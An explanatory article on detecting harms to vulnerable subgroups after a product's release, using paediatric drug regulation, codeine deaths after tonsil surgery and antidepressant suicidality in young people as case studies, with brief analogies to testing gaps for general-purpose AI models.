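# Detecting harms to vulnerable subgroups after an AI model is deployed

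## Why testing before release misses harms to small groups

Post-market surveillance is the search for harms from a product after the public has begun to use it. Regulators developed it for medicines and vaccines because trials before approval enrol a limited number of people for a limited time, and those people seldom represent the patients who later take the drug. AI developers have a similar problem because they test a model with prepared questions and hired testers, then release it to millions of people, including some who are 13 years old or having a psychotic episode.

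A product can pass all its tests and still harm a *subgroup*, meaning a part of the exposed population that shares one or more features, such as males aged 12 to 17. Sometimes the tests include so few members of the subgroup that the harm never occurs. In other cases, the harm occurs but is too small a part of the total to noticeably change the average.

### Two calculations

If a company tests a drug on 3,000 people and none suffers liver failure, the risk may still be above zero. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high it could be. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool safety studies, gives 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for an event's probability when none of *n* participants has the event and *n* is larger than 30. This limit is the risk *p* at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events. The chance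 that none of *n* people has the event is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 people, the limit is one in 1,000.

Suppose that only 60 of the 3,000 are minors. The upper bound on their risk is 3/60, or 5%. So a trial that rules out a risk above one in a thousand for all participants combined cannot rule out a risk of nearly one in twenty for minors. If the drug injured one minor in a hundred, a group of 60 would still show no injuries about 55% of the time. To bring the minors' bound down to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 minors, which would mean enrolling 150,000 people if minors remained 2% of the participants. Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume the investigators looked for the right harm and followed people long enough to see it.

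The second calculation shows how averaging over all users dilutes a harm to a small group. Suppose a product triples the risk of some harm for 2% of its users and leaves everyone else's risk unchanged. The average risk rises by only 4%, since 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. For the average to double, the affected 2% would have to face 51 times the ordinary risk. If the ordinary risk is 1 in 1,000, a study of all users would have to distinguish 1.04 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level, that takes about ten million people in each arm. Comparing exposed and unexposed members of the subgroup alone, at 3 in 1,000 against 1 in 1,000, takes about 8,000 in each arm.

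The obvious remedy is *stratification*, which means computing a statistic separately within each subgroup. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, call a drug effect that differs between kinds of patient "effect modification", and warn that an analyst who does not look for it will see only an average. They also caution that random assignment makes the two arms of a whole trial comparable but may not balance them within a subgroup, so a difference found there can come from some other difference between the people compared. Stratification also requires someone to have recorded the relevant feature. Trials usually record age but may not record a tendency to psychosis.

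### How drug trials came to leave children out

Children have been among the victims of drug disasters from the start of modern regulation. *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) recounts that 353 patients took a preparation called Elixir sulfanilamide in 1937, and 34 children and 71 adults died of kidney failure. Such disasters led to stricter rules on what companies had to show before selling a drug, but they did not bring children into the trials.

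Part of the reason was ethical. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population* (Petkova, Georgieva and colleagues, 2023) traces the protection of children in research to the Nuremberg Code, which permitted experiments only on people able to give informed consent. Later guidelines let parents consent for a child, but under tight conditions. Canada's current policy, for example, allows a trial in children only if researchers cannot achieve its aims another way and the risk is no more than minimal. There were financial reasons too. Children under 14 made up 15% of the EU's population in 2022, and a company that wants to serve them may need several versions of one drug, including a liquid that a four-year-old will swallow. Children are also not a single group for the purposes of a trial, since they range from premature babies to 17-year-olds. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority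 to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe* concludes that market forces alone did not give manufacturers enough reason to overcome these obstacles.

Doctors still had to treat sick children, so they used the drugs that existed. *Off-label* use means prescribing an authorised drug outside the terms of its authorisation, such as for a different age, dose, condition or route. It is legal in the United States and many other countries, and it is often the standard of care. Yuan and colleagues pooled 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 46% of prescriptions were off-label. A further 18%, in the studies that counted them, were for medicines with no marketing authorisation. Off-label prescribing is therefore routine for children in hospital, but its share ranged from about 10% to 87% across studies, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular hospital. It also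 does not cover children treated at home. The evidence for off-label use is often thin. Petkova and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,718 off-label records in which high-quality studies supported only 14%.

This matters because doctors can't reliably set a child's dose by scaling the adult dose down by weight. The organs that clear drugs from the body don't mature in step with weight. A newborn's liver enzymes and kidneys are immature, so a drug can build up to poisonous levels at a dose that looks modest per kilogram. The antibiotic chloramphenicol did this in newborns, and Petkova and colleagues list it with valproate and tetracycline among the drugs that proved toxic in children. Scaling by weight can also give older children too little. *Paediatric Rheumatology Fails to Meet Current Benchmarks* reports that when researchers finally studied the anti-inflammatory drug etodolac in arthritis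 patients aged 6 to 16, the children needed about twice the lower adult dose per kilogram. Body composition also affects dosing, because water-soluble and fat-soluble drugs spread differently through an obese child's body. No single correction factor accounts for all these differences, and a drug can act differently on a developing body even when its concentration in the blood is right.

### What the paediatric drug laws changed

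The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, first tried to fill the gap through its own rules. A 1994 rule required companies to put any information they had about children on a drug's label. In 1997 Congress offered companies six more months without generic competition if they completed the paediatric studies the FDA requested. The FDA's 1998 Pediatric Rule made some studies compulsory, but a federal court struck it down in October 2002 because the agency had exceeded its authority (Karst, 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*).

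Congress then wrote both approaches into law. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 (BPCA) kept the voluntary studies and the six-month reward. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 (PREA) let the FDA require studies in children for a new drug, or for an old drug with a new use, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration. Under PREA, the FDA can require studies only for the condition for which the company seeks approval, while studies under the BPCA can cover other conditions. The EU's Paediatric Regulation of 2007 combined the two approaches. A company must submit a paediatric investigation plan for every new medicine unless it obtains a waiver, and it can earn longer market protection in return.

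These laws produced a lot of information. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* counts 768 products whose US labels gained paediatric information between 2002 and 2019. Of these, 63% came under the compulsory law alone, 21% under the voluntary law alone, and the rest under both. European regulators had authorised more than 260 medicines for children under the new rules by 2016.

The American laws also require a second review after approval. Eighteen months after a paediatric labelling change, FDA staff review the reports of harm in children who took the product and present the results to a committee of outside experts, according to the slides for the FDA's *Pediatric Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). This review is needed even after a completed paediatric study because, by the rule of three, a study of 200 children with no serious injuries cannot rule out a risk of 1.5%.

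Large gaps remain, and the first is delay. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2023 with a requirement under PREA to study them in children. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had finished 24.3% by the original deadline and 55% overall. Ten years after approval, only 52.8% of the drugs had any results from these studies on their labels. New approvals for use in children took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label. Findings that a drug was unsafe or did not work in children took 8.3 years, though that average is imprecise because it rests on just seven drugs. In the meantime, doctors prescribing those seven drugs off-label had no warning on the label from the required studies.

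Weak enforcement may be part of the explanation. The FDA could publish a letter naming a late company, and in theory seize the product or seek an injunction, but until this year PREA barred it from imposing fines. By November 2025 its drug centre had listed 187 such letters. A law of 3 February 2026 removed the bar for companies that show "a lack of due diligence", and it is too early to know whether companies now meet their deadlines. Karst warns that paediatric studies are expensive enough to make a profitable drug worthless, and that a company may respond by withdrawing the drug, which would not help children. He adds that a company might avoid the duty by winning approval for a generic copy of its own product and giving up the original approval, since PREA does not apply to generic drugs. He knows of no case in which the FDA has allowed this.

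Other medicines fall outside the laws by design. PREA exempts drugs for rare diseases, apart from certain cancer drugs, and the American and European incentives do little for old medicines whose patents have expired. These include many of the medicines that children need most, and only a third of the drugs on the World Health Organization's essential list for children come in a form suited to their age. A regulation published on 3 December 2026 folds the EU's paediatric provisions into its general pharmaceutical law, and most of it applies from December 2028. In *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), EPTRI, a European network for paediatric research, welcomes the regulation's tighter criteria for waivers and more flexible investigation plans. It is less sure that the EU's medicines agency will keep a permanent body of paediatric experts, and it wants dedicated funding for the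 studies.

General-purpose AI models have a comparable gap. Minors and people in crisis use them, but developers rarely recruit either group for tests before release, and it would be unethical to give an unproven chatbot to a suicidal 15-year-old to see what happens. Makers of medical AI devices often leave children out of their tests as well. A drug label states the ages and conditions for which a regulator has seen evidence, but a general-purpose model has no such approved uses, so its users cannot tell when they have gone beyond what the developer tested.

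### The basic terms of surveillance

Harms that testing missed have to be found during use, and the terms for doing this come from drug safety. An *adverse event* is a harmful occurrence after exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. A boy who has a seizure the day after taking a new medicine has had an adverse event, even if he has had epilepsy for years. If his mother, his doctor or the manufacturer suspects the medicine and tells the regulator without being asked, that is a *spontaneous report*. A *signal* is evidence suggesting a new causal link, or a new aspect of a known one, that merits investigation but does not establish that the product is to blame. An example is evidence that a known side effect is much worse in teenagers.

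Reports alone rarely show whether a product is causing harm. Suppose a regulator receives 12 reports of seizures in adolescents during a drug's first year on sale. To calculate a rate, it needs the *denominator*, the number of people or uses exposed. If 100,000 adolescents took the drug that year, the reported rate is 12 per 100,000. The regulator must then compare this with the *background rate*, which is how often the event occurs in the same group without the product. The reports are alarming if the background rate is 1 per 100,000. But if it is 50 per 100,000, there are fewer reports than would be expected even without the drug, which suggests that many cases went unreported.

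That last problem is *under-reporting*, where harms go unreported because the family didn't connect them to the drug or the doctor had no time to fill in the form. If only one seizure in ten was reported, the 12 reports represent 120 seizures. *Stimulated reporting* inflates the count instead. For example, a newspaper story about the drug might prompt 40 reports in a month from families reconsidering seizures that happened long before, even though the number of seizures hasn't changed. Both distortions can differ between subgroups. A teenager who hides a symptom from his parents, or a patient too ill to recognise one, may be missing from the reports precisely because he is vulnerable.

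Many reports are also incomplete. de Bie, Ferrajolo and colleagues (2015), in *Pediatric Drug Safety Surveillance in FDA-AERS*, examined the 3.7 million reports in the FDA's public database for 2004 to 2011 and had to exclude a third of them because the age or the event was missing. A report without an age cannot be counted in any age group.

Spontaneous reports still have strengths. They can come from anyone, about any product on the market, including off-label use in children whom no trial enrolled. The FDA considers them most useful for events that are otherwise rare and follow soon after exposure, and less useful for events that are common anyway, take a long time to develop, or resemble the illness being treated. They are therefore better suited to detecting a severe allergic reaction within an hour of exposure than suicidal thoughts in a depressed teenager. The agency also says it cannot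 use these reports to calculate how often an event occurs. Analysts can partly work around the missing denominator by comparing one product's reports with those of others, a method called disproportionality analysis, but this does not produce a rate of harm.

*Active surveillance* means searching a defined population's records for harms instead of waiting for reports. Investigators might take the insurance claims of two million adolescents, identify those who filled a prescription for the drug, and count hospital visits for seizures among them and among similar adolescents who did not take it. The records supply both the denominator and the background rate, and they include seizures that nobody suspected the drug of causing. The search still misses adolescents who never sought care, because it finds only what a clinician recorded. It also usually starts from a particular suspicion, so the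 FDA mostly uses the two methods in sequence. It forms a hypothesis from spontaneous reports, then uses large healthcare databases such as Sentinel, its national monitoring system, to help test the hypothesis.

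## Codeine after tonsil surgery: a risk found from a few case reports

Codeine is a mild opioid that doctors have prescribed for pain and coughs for decades. In 2011 about 1.7 million children in the United States received a prescription for it as a painkiller. In February 2013 the FDA added its strongest warning to the label, against giving codeine for pain to any child who has just had the tonsils or adenoids (similar tissue behind the nose) removed. According to the FDA's *Safety review update of codeine use in children* (2013), a search of reports going back to 1969 had found 13 children who died or overdosed. The agency also had two cases from a survey of surgeons, but it cited no trial or database study that measured the risk.

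### How codeine can stop a child's breathing

Codeine has only weak effects of its own. It relieves pain mainly because a liver enzyme, CYP2D6, converts it into morphine, as *Pharmacogenomics and Opioid Analgesics* explains. Morphine also dulls the brain's normal response to a buildup of carbon dioxide in the blood, which is to make a person breathe harder.

The amount of morphine a child makes from codeine depends on the gene for the enzyme. People with normal enzyme activity are called "extensive metabolisers". People with two non-working copies of the gene make almost no morphine, so they get little pain relief. "Ultra-rapid metabolisers" have extra working copies, and *Relationship Between Severe Respiratory Depression and Codeine-Containing Antitussives in Children* reports that they convert 5 to 30 times the normal amount of codeine to morphine.

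Most of the children in the published cases also had obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway closes repeatedly during sleep. Surgeons often treat it in children by removing the tonsils, but the airway may still be narrow for the first few nights after surgery. According to *Doing without codeine*, low oxygen may also make the brain's opioid receptors more sensitive to morphine.

The danger therefore builds up at home, where a parent gives the syrup every few hours and the child's liver turns each dose into far more morphine than the doctor intended. The child then falls asleep with a partly blocked airway. Carbon dioxide rises, the brain responds only weakly to it, and breathing slows or stops.

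The subgroup at risk is young children who have extra copies of the gene and have surgery for sleep apnoea. A surgeon knows the child's age and condition, but doctors do not routinely test for the extra copies, and no reporting form recorded all three facts.

The genotype is much more common in some populations than in others. *Sleep-Disordered Breathing and Interactions with Opioids* gives rates of about 1–2% in Northern Europe, up to 10% around the Mediterranean, and 16–28% in North Africa and the Middle East. *Pain Management in Children Admitted to the Emergency Room* gives a different estimate for Europe, 3–10%. In 2012 the FDA estimated 1–7% of people overall and up to 28% in some ethnic groups, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

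These differences affect whether a trial reveals the risk. Suppose one ultra-rapid metaboliser in 20 stops breathing when given codeine after this operation, and a company tests the drug on 200 patients who have had it. If 2% of the patients are ultra-rapid metabolisers, the trial includes four people at risk, and there is an 81% chance that none of them stops breathing. If 28% are, the trial includes 56 people at risk, and the chance of seeing no cases falls to 6%.

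However, the genotype alone is rarely fatal. If 1% to 7% of the American children who received codeine in 2011 were ultra-rapid metabolisers, there were 17,000 to 119,000 of them in that year alone. The FDA's search found ten deaths in 43 years. Even if the agency heard of only one death in a hundred, nearly all the ultra-rapid metabolisers who took codeine survived. The definition of the vulnerable subgroup therefore has to include the child's condition as well as the genotype.

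### From the first cases to the restrictions

The European Food Safety Authority's *Update of the Scientific Opinion on opium alkaloids in poppy seeds* describes an early case that Voronov and colleagues published in 2007. A boy of 29 months received two doses of codeine in hospital after his operation and five more at home over the next day and night. Four hours after the last dose, his mother found him unresponsive and not breathing. He survived with a brain injury. Each dose was 1.75 mg per kilogram of body weight, well above the 0.5 to 1 mg that European labels later set for older children, so the large doses, as well as a fast metabolism, may have contributed.

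The next case was more persuasive. In 2009 Ciszkowski and colleagues described a two-year-old with sleep apnoea who had outpatient surgery and went home with codeine at the correct dose. HealthDay's *Post-Tonsillectomy Codeine May Pose Dangers* reports that he developed a fever and wheezing two nights later and was dead by morning. He was an ultra-rapid metaboliser, and his blood contained 32 nanograms of morphine per millilitre. *Codeine in mothers and children* (2014) cites earlier research in which levels above 20 depressed children's breathing. But the autopsy also found pneumonia, which may have contributed to his death.

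*More codeine fatalities after tonsillectomy in North American children* (Kelly, Rieder and colleagues, 2012) reported three more cases. Two children with extra gene copies died, and a third child, an extensive metaboliser, nearly died. One of the two who died was a four-year-old First Nations boy from northern Ontario, who had left hospital the day before his death, according to Medical Xpress' *Children's deaths linked to post-tonsillectomy codeine, study says* (2012).

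The FDA announced a review on 15 August 2012, citing three deaths and one near-death in children aged two to five. The announcement prompted a committee of ear, nose and throat surgeons to offer the agency unpublished results from its survey of colleagues about deaths and serious injuries after tonsil surgery, as *New Evidence about an Old Drug* (2013) describes. The results included the deaths of a three-year-old with an ultra-rapid metabolizer genotype and a 12-year-old with high levels of morphine in the blood. The boxed warning came six months after the announcement.

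European regulators moved at about the same speed. The British regulator asked for an EU-wide review on 3 October 2012, and the restrictions were final by 26 June 2013, according to *Codeine-containing medicines* from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EMA limited codeine for pain to patients over 12 and ruled it out for anyone under 18 having tonsils or adenoids removed for sleep apnoea. In April 2015 it set similar limits on codeine in cough and cold medicines.

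The FDA took longer to restrict codeine beyond its use after tonsil surgery. In December 2015, 20 of the 29 voting members of an advisory committee favoured ruling it out for pain and cough in everyone under 18, Patient Safety Solutions reports. Sixteen months later, the agency made a narrower decision, ruling out codeine for children under 12 and warning against it for those aged 12 to 18 who are obese or have sleep apnoea or severe lung disease (FDA, 2017).

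| Review | Reports covered | Cases | Deaths | Genotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, February 2013 | 1969 to May 2012 | 13 deaths or overdoses | 10 | Known for 7: 3 ultra-rapid, 1 probably ultra-rapid, 3 extensive |
| EMA, June 2013 | Dates not given | 6 with depressed breathing after tonsil surgery | 3 | "Some" ultra-rapid |
| FDA, April 2017 | January 1969 to May 2015 | 64 with depressed breathing | 24 | Known for 10: 7 ultra-rapid, 3 extensive |

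The first search found 13 cases by counting deaths and overdoses, while the second, three years later, found 64 by counting all serious breathing problems. The rise therefore does not show that the harm grew fivefold. Publicity in 2012 and 2013 may also have prompted reports of older cases, but the FDA did not publish the date of each report, so outsiders cannot tell how many.

No one can turn these counts into a rate, because the 64 cases came from around the world over 46 years, while the FDA gave the number of children exposed only for the United States and only for single years.

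### Why so few reports were enough

Otherwise healthy toddlers seldom stop breathing in their sleep, so each case stood out. But breathing trouble is more common after tonsil surgery even without codeine, because sleep apnoea and the operation can both cause it. A count of deaths alone would therefore have left codeine's role in doubt.

The timing helped connect the deaths with codeine. In the FDA's 2017 review, the children had taken between one and 18 doses, with a median of five, before their breathing failed. Doctors could also check whether codeine was responsible in individual patients. If it was, the blood should contain too much morphine, and a genetic test might show why. Of the 15 reports that gave blood levels of codeine or morphine, 13 showed levels above the therapeutic range.

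Of the 64 reports, 49 gave no blood levels and 54 gave no genotype. The FDA's database search for its 2013 review found 13 cases, and only the seven that doctors had also described in journals included a genotype. The argument therefore depended mostly on a few well-investigated cases, and the other reports did little more than raise the case count.

Restricting codeine also meant giving up little benefit, because the EMA found that it relieved children's pain no better than anti-inflammatory drugs and other non-opioid painkillers. If codeine had been the only effective treatment, three deaths in six cases would have been a much weaker reason to restrict it.

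The FDA ruled out codeine for every child having the operation. It did not recommend routine genetic testing, because some people with normal metabolism can make nearly as much morphine as ultra-rapid metabolisers do. In Northern Europe, a rule like this withholds codeine from 98 or 99 children to protect one or two, but a surgeon can apply it without a laboratory test.

### A retracted case with the same mechanism

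Another codeine case had already made this mechanism well known. In 2006 the Toronto paediatrician Gideon Koren and colleagues described in *The Lancet* a baby who died 13 days after birth. They concluded that his mother was an ultra-rapid metaboliser and had passed him a lethal amount of morphine in her milk. The FDA warned nursing mothers about codeine in 2007, and both its 2017 decision and the EMA's 2013 review cited the case.

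*The Lancet* retracted the report in November 2026, after an inquiry by Koren's former hospital found that it omitted key data, including the concentrations of codeine and paracetamol in the baby's blood. The inquiry called this falsification (The Canadian Press, *The fallout of a Lancet study*, 2026). The baby's mother says the original manuscript contained the data and the journal asked for a shorter version. The journal confirms the request but holds authors responsible for what they publish.

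Toxicologists had questioned the report since 2008. Zipursky and Juurlink (2020) judged opioid poisoning through breast milk extremely unlikely. They calculated that the baby's blood contained about 100 times as much codeine as breast milk could have supplied, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026). The retraction notice does not address whether advice to nursing mothers should change.

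This matters for the tonsil cases because Koren also co-wrote the 2009 and 2012 papers. Those papers supplied four of the seven published cases in the FDA's first review, and the three deaths and one near-death in its August 2012 announcement match those four children. The retraction does not cover either paper, and other evidence supports the risk. Voronov's patient and the surgeons' two cases came from other sources, and the FDA's 2017 review counted five deaths in ultra-rapid metabolisers, two more than Koren's papers described. The children in these cases also swallowed the codeine themselves, so the cases don't depend on the assumption that a dangerous dose could pass through milk.

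A few good case reports were convincing because the mechanism was already known, but this also made a doubtful report easier to believe. The journal's readers could have spotted the problem with that report in 2006 if they had seen the blood levels.

### How long detection took

Five years passed between Voronov's case and the FDA's announcement. The true delay may be much longer, since the agency's reports went back to 1969, but its summaries do not date the earliest death after tonsil surgery. The agency already knew about ultra-rapid metabolisers in 2007, when it issued a warning about breast milk, but it did not warn about children who took codeine themselves until 2012.

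The delay was probably partly because the deaths resembled complications of surgery or sleep apnoea. They also often happened at home, after the surgeon had stopped monitoring the child. Recognising codeine's role required a toxicology test and then a genetic test, and most people who sent in reports had neither result. The evidence was also scattered across the FDA's database, medical journals and the surgeons' survey.

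Active surveillance would have been limited by the same missing feature, because insurance records show prescriptions and operations but seldom genotypes. An analyst could have compared children who did and did not receive codeine after surgery, but could not have separated out the ultra-rapid metabolisers. Estimates from broader groups can also be too imprecise to be reassuring. Japan's health ministry reported that fewer than 1% of children given codeine had severe breathing problems, which could still mean almost 10,000 cases per million children given the drug.

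### What replaced codeine

The EMA's *EU collaborative study* (2021) tracked prescriptions in France, Germany, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2017. Codeine use in children under 12 fell almost to zero in all five countries. The restrictions don't explain the whole decline, because prescribing was already falling in Spain and the UK. Doctors in Germany and Norway switched to painkillers such as ibuprofen and paracetamol, while those in France, Norway and the UK also prescribed more of other opioids, mainly tramadol. The databases did not record medicines bought without a prescription, so the study probably missed some of the switch to ordinary painkillers.

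After the boxed warning, one in 20 privately insured American children still received codeine following tonsil or adenoid surgery, according to the University of Michigan's *Black box warning slows, but doesn't stop, codeine for kids*.

Tramadol was a poor substitute for codeine because CYP2D6 also converts it into a stronger opioid. By March 2016 the FDA had received nine reports of depressed breathing in children who took tramadol, including three deaths. One survivor, a French five-year-old with extra copies of the CYP2D6 gene, needed resuscitation the morning after a single dose following tonsil surgery. In 2017 the FDA ruled out tramadol for pain in children under 12, and for pain after tonsil surgery in anyone under 18.

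## Antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in adolescents: a risk that reports could not settle

Codeine's harms stood out against a low background rate, but suicidal behaviour has a high background rate among people who take antidepressants. Doctors prescribe these drugs mainly for depression, which itself causes suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. If a depressed 15-year-old attempts suicide a week after the first pill, no blood test can show whether the drug contributed. Regulators did not settle whether antidepressants contribute to suicidal behaviour in adolescents until 2004, when they counted the harms again in trials that drug companies had already run.

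### Why reports and records could not answer the question

A psychiatry textbook warned as early as 1960 that the risk of suicide returns as patients on antidepressants begin to recover. *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)* (Laughren, 2006), a memo from the head of the FDA's psychiatry division, gives the usual explanation, which is that the drug restores a patient's energy before it lifts their mood, so the patient becomes able to act on suicidal impulses. For decades, drug labels carried advice to watch high-risk patients closely at the start of treatment but did not list the drug as a possible cause of the risk.

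In 1990 the Harvard psychiatrist Martin Teicher and colleagues described six adults who became suicidal while taking fluoxetine (Prozac). The FDA searched its spontaneous reports and found many about suicidal patients on the drug. In September 1991 it presented them to an advisory committee, but also showed that reporting had risen after Teicher's paper and other publicity, the pattern expected when publicity stimulates reporting. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, presented pooled results from its trials in adults, which showed no increase in suicidality. Most of the committee saw no clear evidence of a risk, and the label did not change.

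Later trials show why the reports were so hard to interpret. Over a few months, about 2% of young patients on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 4% of those on an antidepressant. At those rates, 100,000 treated patients would have 4,000 such events, 2,000 of which would have happened without the drug. If the regulator received 200 reports, it could not tell from them whether they were 5% of 4,000 events or 10% of the 2,000 expected if the drug had no effect.

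Medical records supply the missing denominator, but they bring in *confounding by indication*, which means mistaking the effect of the condition that led someone to use a product for the effect of the product. Doctors are more likely to prescribe an antidepressant to a severely depressed teenager than to a mildly depressed one, and they often do so just after a crisis. Treated teenagers would therefore attempt suicide more often even if the drug did nothing. (A chatbot that people turn to in a suicidal crisis presents the same difficulty.)

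*Suicide Attempts Among Patients Starting Depression Treatment With Medications or Psychotherapy* (2007) compares people who started medication with people who started talking therapy. Suicide attempts followed the same pattern over time in both groups, including among adolescents and young adults. A cluster of attempts around the first prescription is therefore weak evidence that the drug caused them, since a similar cluster occurs around the first therapy session.

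Studies of records did suggest that age mattered. Laughren cites a 2006 study by Olfson and colleagues of severely depressed patients who had needed hospital care. Antidepressants were not associated with suicide attempts in adults, but among patients aged 6 to 18 the odds of an attempt were 1.52 times as high with treatment as without it. The odds of death by suicide in this age group were 15.6 times as high, but there were so few deaths that the confidence interval ran from 1.65 to infinity. Laughren notes that doctors may have given the drugs to the sicker children, so the study could not show whether the drugs caused the difference.

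### Reopening the company trials

Random assignment removes this confounding because chance, not the doctor, decides who gets the drug. Companies had run many trials of the newer antidepressants in children and adolescents but left many of them unpublished. In 2003, regulators reviewing the trials of one drug, paroxetine, noticed a possible excess of suicidal events. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, said in May that doctors should not give paroxetine to anyone under 18, and that the FDA advised against it for depressed children days later. According to *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, the FDA had done a preliminary review of eight antidepressants by October but could neither establish a link nor rule one out.

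One obstacle was that companies had recorded suicidal events inconsistently. In Study 329, a trial that gave paroxetine to 93 adolescents, the published article listed five such events on the drug, mostly under the label "emotional lability". The FDA therefore commissioned suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events from all the trials using one set of definitions. The experts did not know which patients had taken the drug, since knowing could have made them readier to call an ambiguous overdose a suicide attempt if the patient was on an antidepressant. They counted eight events on paroxetine in Study 329. Years later, independent researchers reviewed the trial's original case forms and counted ten.

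The FDA then pooled 24 short placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 patients. Tarek Hammad and two colleagues at the agency published the analysis in 2006. Patients on antidepressants were 1.95 times as likely as those on placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). The average risk was 4% on antidepressants and 2% on placebo. Laughren calls this the first systematic demonstration that the drugs could cause suicidality (suicidal thoughts and behaviour).

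No single trial could have shown this. The average trial had about 180 patients, so each arm would have had two to four events. Reliably distinguishing 4% from 2% takes about 1,100 patients per arm by the standard formula.

None of the patients died by suicide, but this offers limited reassurance. If about 2,200 of them took an antidepressant, the upper limit on the risk of suicide over a few months is roughly one in 700, by the rule of three. Most of the trials also excluded patients who were already suicidal, and participants saw clinicians often.

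Later analyses found a risk in the same direction, though some put it lower. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* reports an odds ratio of 1.67 from European regulators' trials in young people treated for depression. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and for rare events it is close to the ratio of the risks. The same review cites a larger analysis by Bridge and colleagues, in which antidepressants added 0.7 percentage points to the risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. On that estimate, treatment would cause one additional case for every 143 young people treated, while one in eight would benefit.

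Critics object that most of the events were suicidal thoughts, not attempts. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, the psychiatrists George Dawson and Ronald Pies (2026) argue that counting the two together obscures the most serious risk, because suicidal thoughts are a poor predictor of later suicide. Spielmans and colleagues reply that in adolescents such thoughts do predict attempts. They can both be right, because most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide but are more likely to do so than people without them.

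Whether a trial detects the harm also depends on the measure it uses. In GlaxoSmithKline's own reanalysis of its paediatric paroxetine trials, 3.4% of patients on the drug had a suicide-related event, against 0.9% on placebo, but the suicide questions on the trials' depression rating scales showed no difference. This discrepancy weakens the 2012 conclusion by Gibbons and colleagues that fluoxetine did not raise the risk in the young, because their reanalysis of fluoxetine trials used one of these questions.

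Event counts also depend on how researchers assign events to groups. In the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, a publicly funded trial, 10 of 109 patients on fluoxetine had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 3 of 112 on placebo. In a later paper covering 36 weeks, the same team counted 12 patients with events in the placebo group. Spielmans and colleagues point out that nine of those 12 were taking an antidepressant when the event occurred.

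### The effect changes direction with age

After the paediatric result, the FDA's advisers asked for the same analysis in adults. For *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (2009), Stone, Laughren and colleagues obtained patient-level data on 99,231 people in 372 trials. The companies searched their records for text such as "overdos-", "hang" and "gas", and discarded false matches such as "epigastric pain". Raters who did not know which treatment each person had received then classified the events. Suicidal events were very rare among people treated for non-psychiatric conditions, so the main analysis covered the 77,207 participants with psychiatric disorders.

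| Age | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Change per 1,000 people treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 64 of 4,780 | 21 of 2,621 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 5.3 more |
| 25 to 64 | 238 of 41,331 | 152 of 22,126 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 1.5 fewer |
| 65 and over | 12 of 3,907 | 24 of 2,397 | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 6.3 fewer |
| All ages | 314 of 50,043 | 197 of 27,164 | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) | 1.3 fewer |

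The figures in the table count suicidal thoughts and behaviour together. The contrast between age groups was sharper for behaviour alone, with an odds ratio of 2.30 in people under 25, about 1 in those aged 25 to 64, and 0.06 in those aged 65 and over, though the last figure is based on only eight events.

The bottom row, which averages over all ages, shows a slight overall reduction in suicidality on antidepressants. People under 25 made up just under 10% of the participants, and the extra events among them were almost exactly cancelled by the events avoided among people over 65, so the average reflects the effect on middle-aged participants. The earlier dilution example, in which a harm to 2% of users barely moves the average, assumed that the product left everyone else's risk unchanged. Here antidepressants lowered the risk for others, so larger trials would only have made the misleading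 average more precise.

The average also depends on who enrolled. If people under 25 had made up more than about 27% of participants, the same results at each age would have produced an average showing net harm. Stone and colleagues therefore warn against applying their overall estimate to other populations.

The result for the under-25s is uncertain, since its interval just includes no effect, but the evidence that the effect varies with age is much stronger. The odds ratio was about twice as high in people under 25 as in older adults (95% interval 1.26 to 3.34), and it fell by 2.6% with each year of age. The researchers had decided to examine young adults ahead of other age groups because they most resemble adolescents, so they did not pick this pattern out of dozens of comparisons, where one could appear by chance.

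An alternative explanation is that the drugs made patients more likely to *report* suicidal thoughts, either because they felt well enough to talk or because side effects brought them to the doctor. Stone and colleagues doubt this because better reporting would not easily explain why the effect reversed with age, or why it was stronger for suicidal acts than for thoughts. The increase among under-25s also seemed largest in patients with psychiatric disorders other than depression. The researchers suggest that the drugs have two separate effects, provoking suicidality in some patients and relieving the depression that causes it in others, with the balance between them depending on age.

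Only a regulator could easily have done this analysis, because most of the trials were unpublished and the published articles seldom mentioned suicidality. When Fergusson and colleagues reviewed published trials in 2005, they had no information on adverse events for 58% of the eligible patients. Gunnell and colleagues could not separate patients by age because they worked from summaries that companies had given the British regulator.

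### The boxed warnings and the fall in treatment

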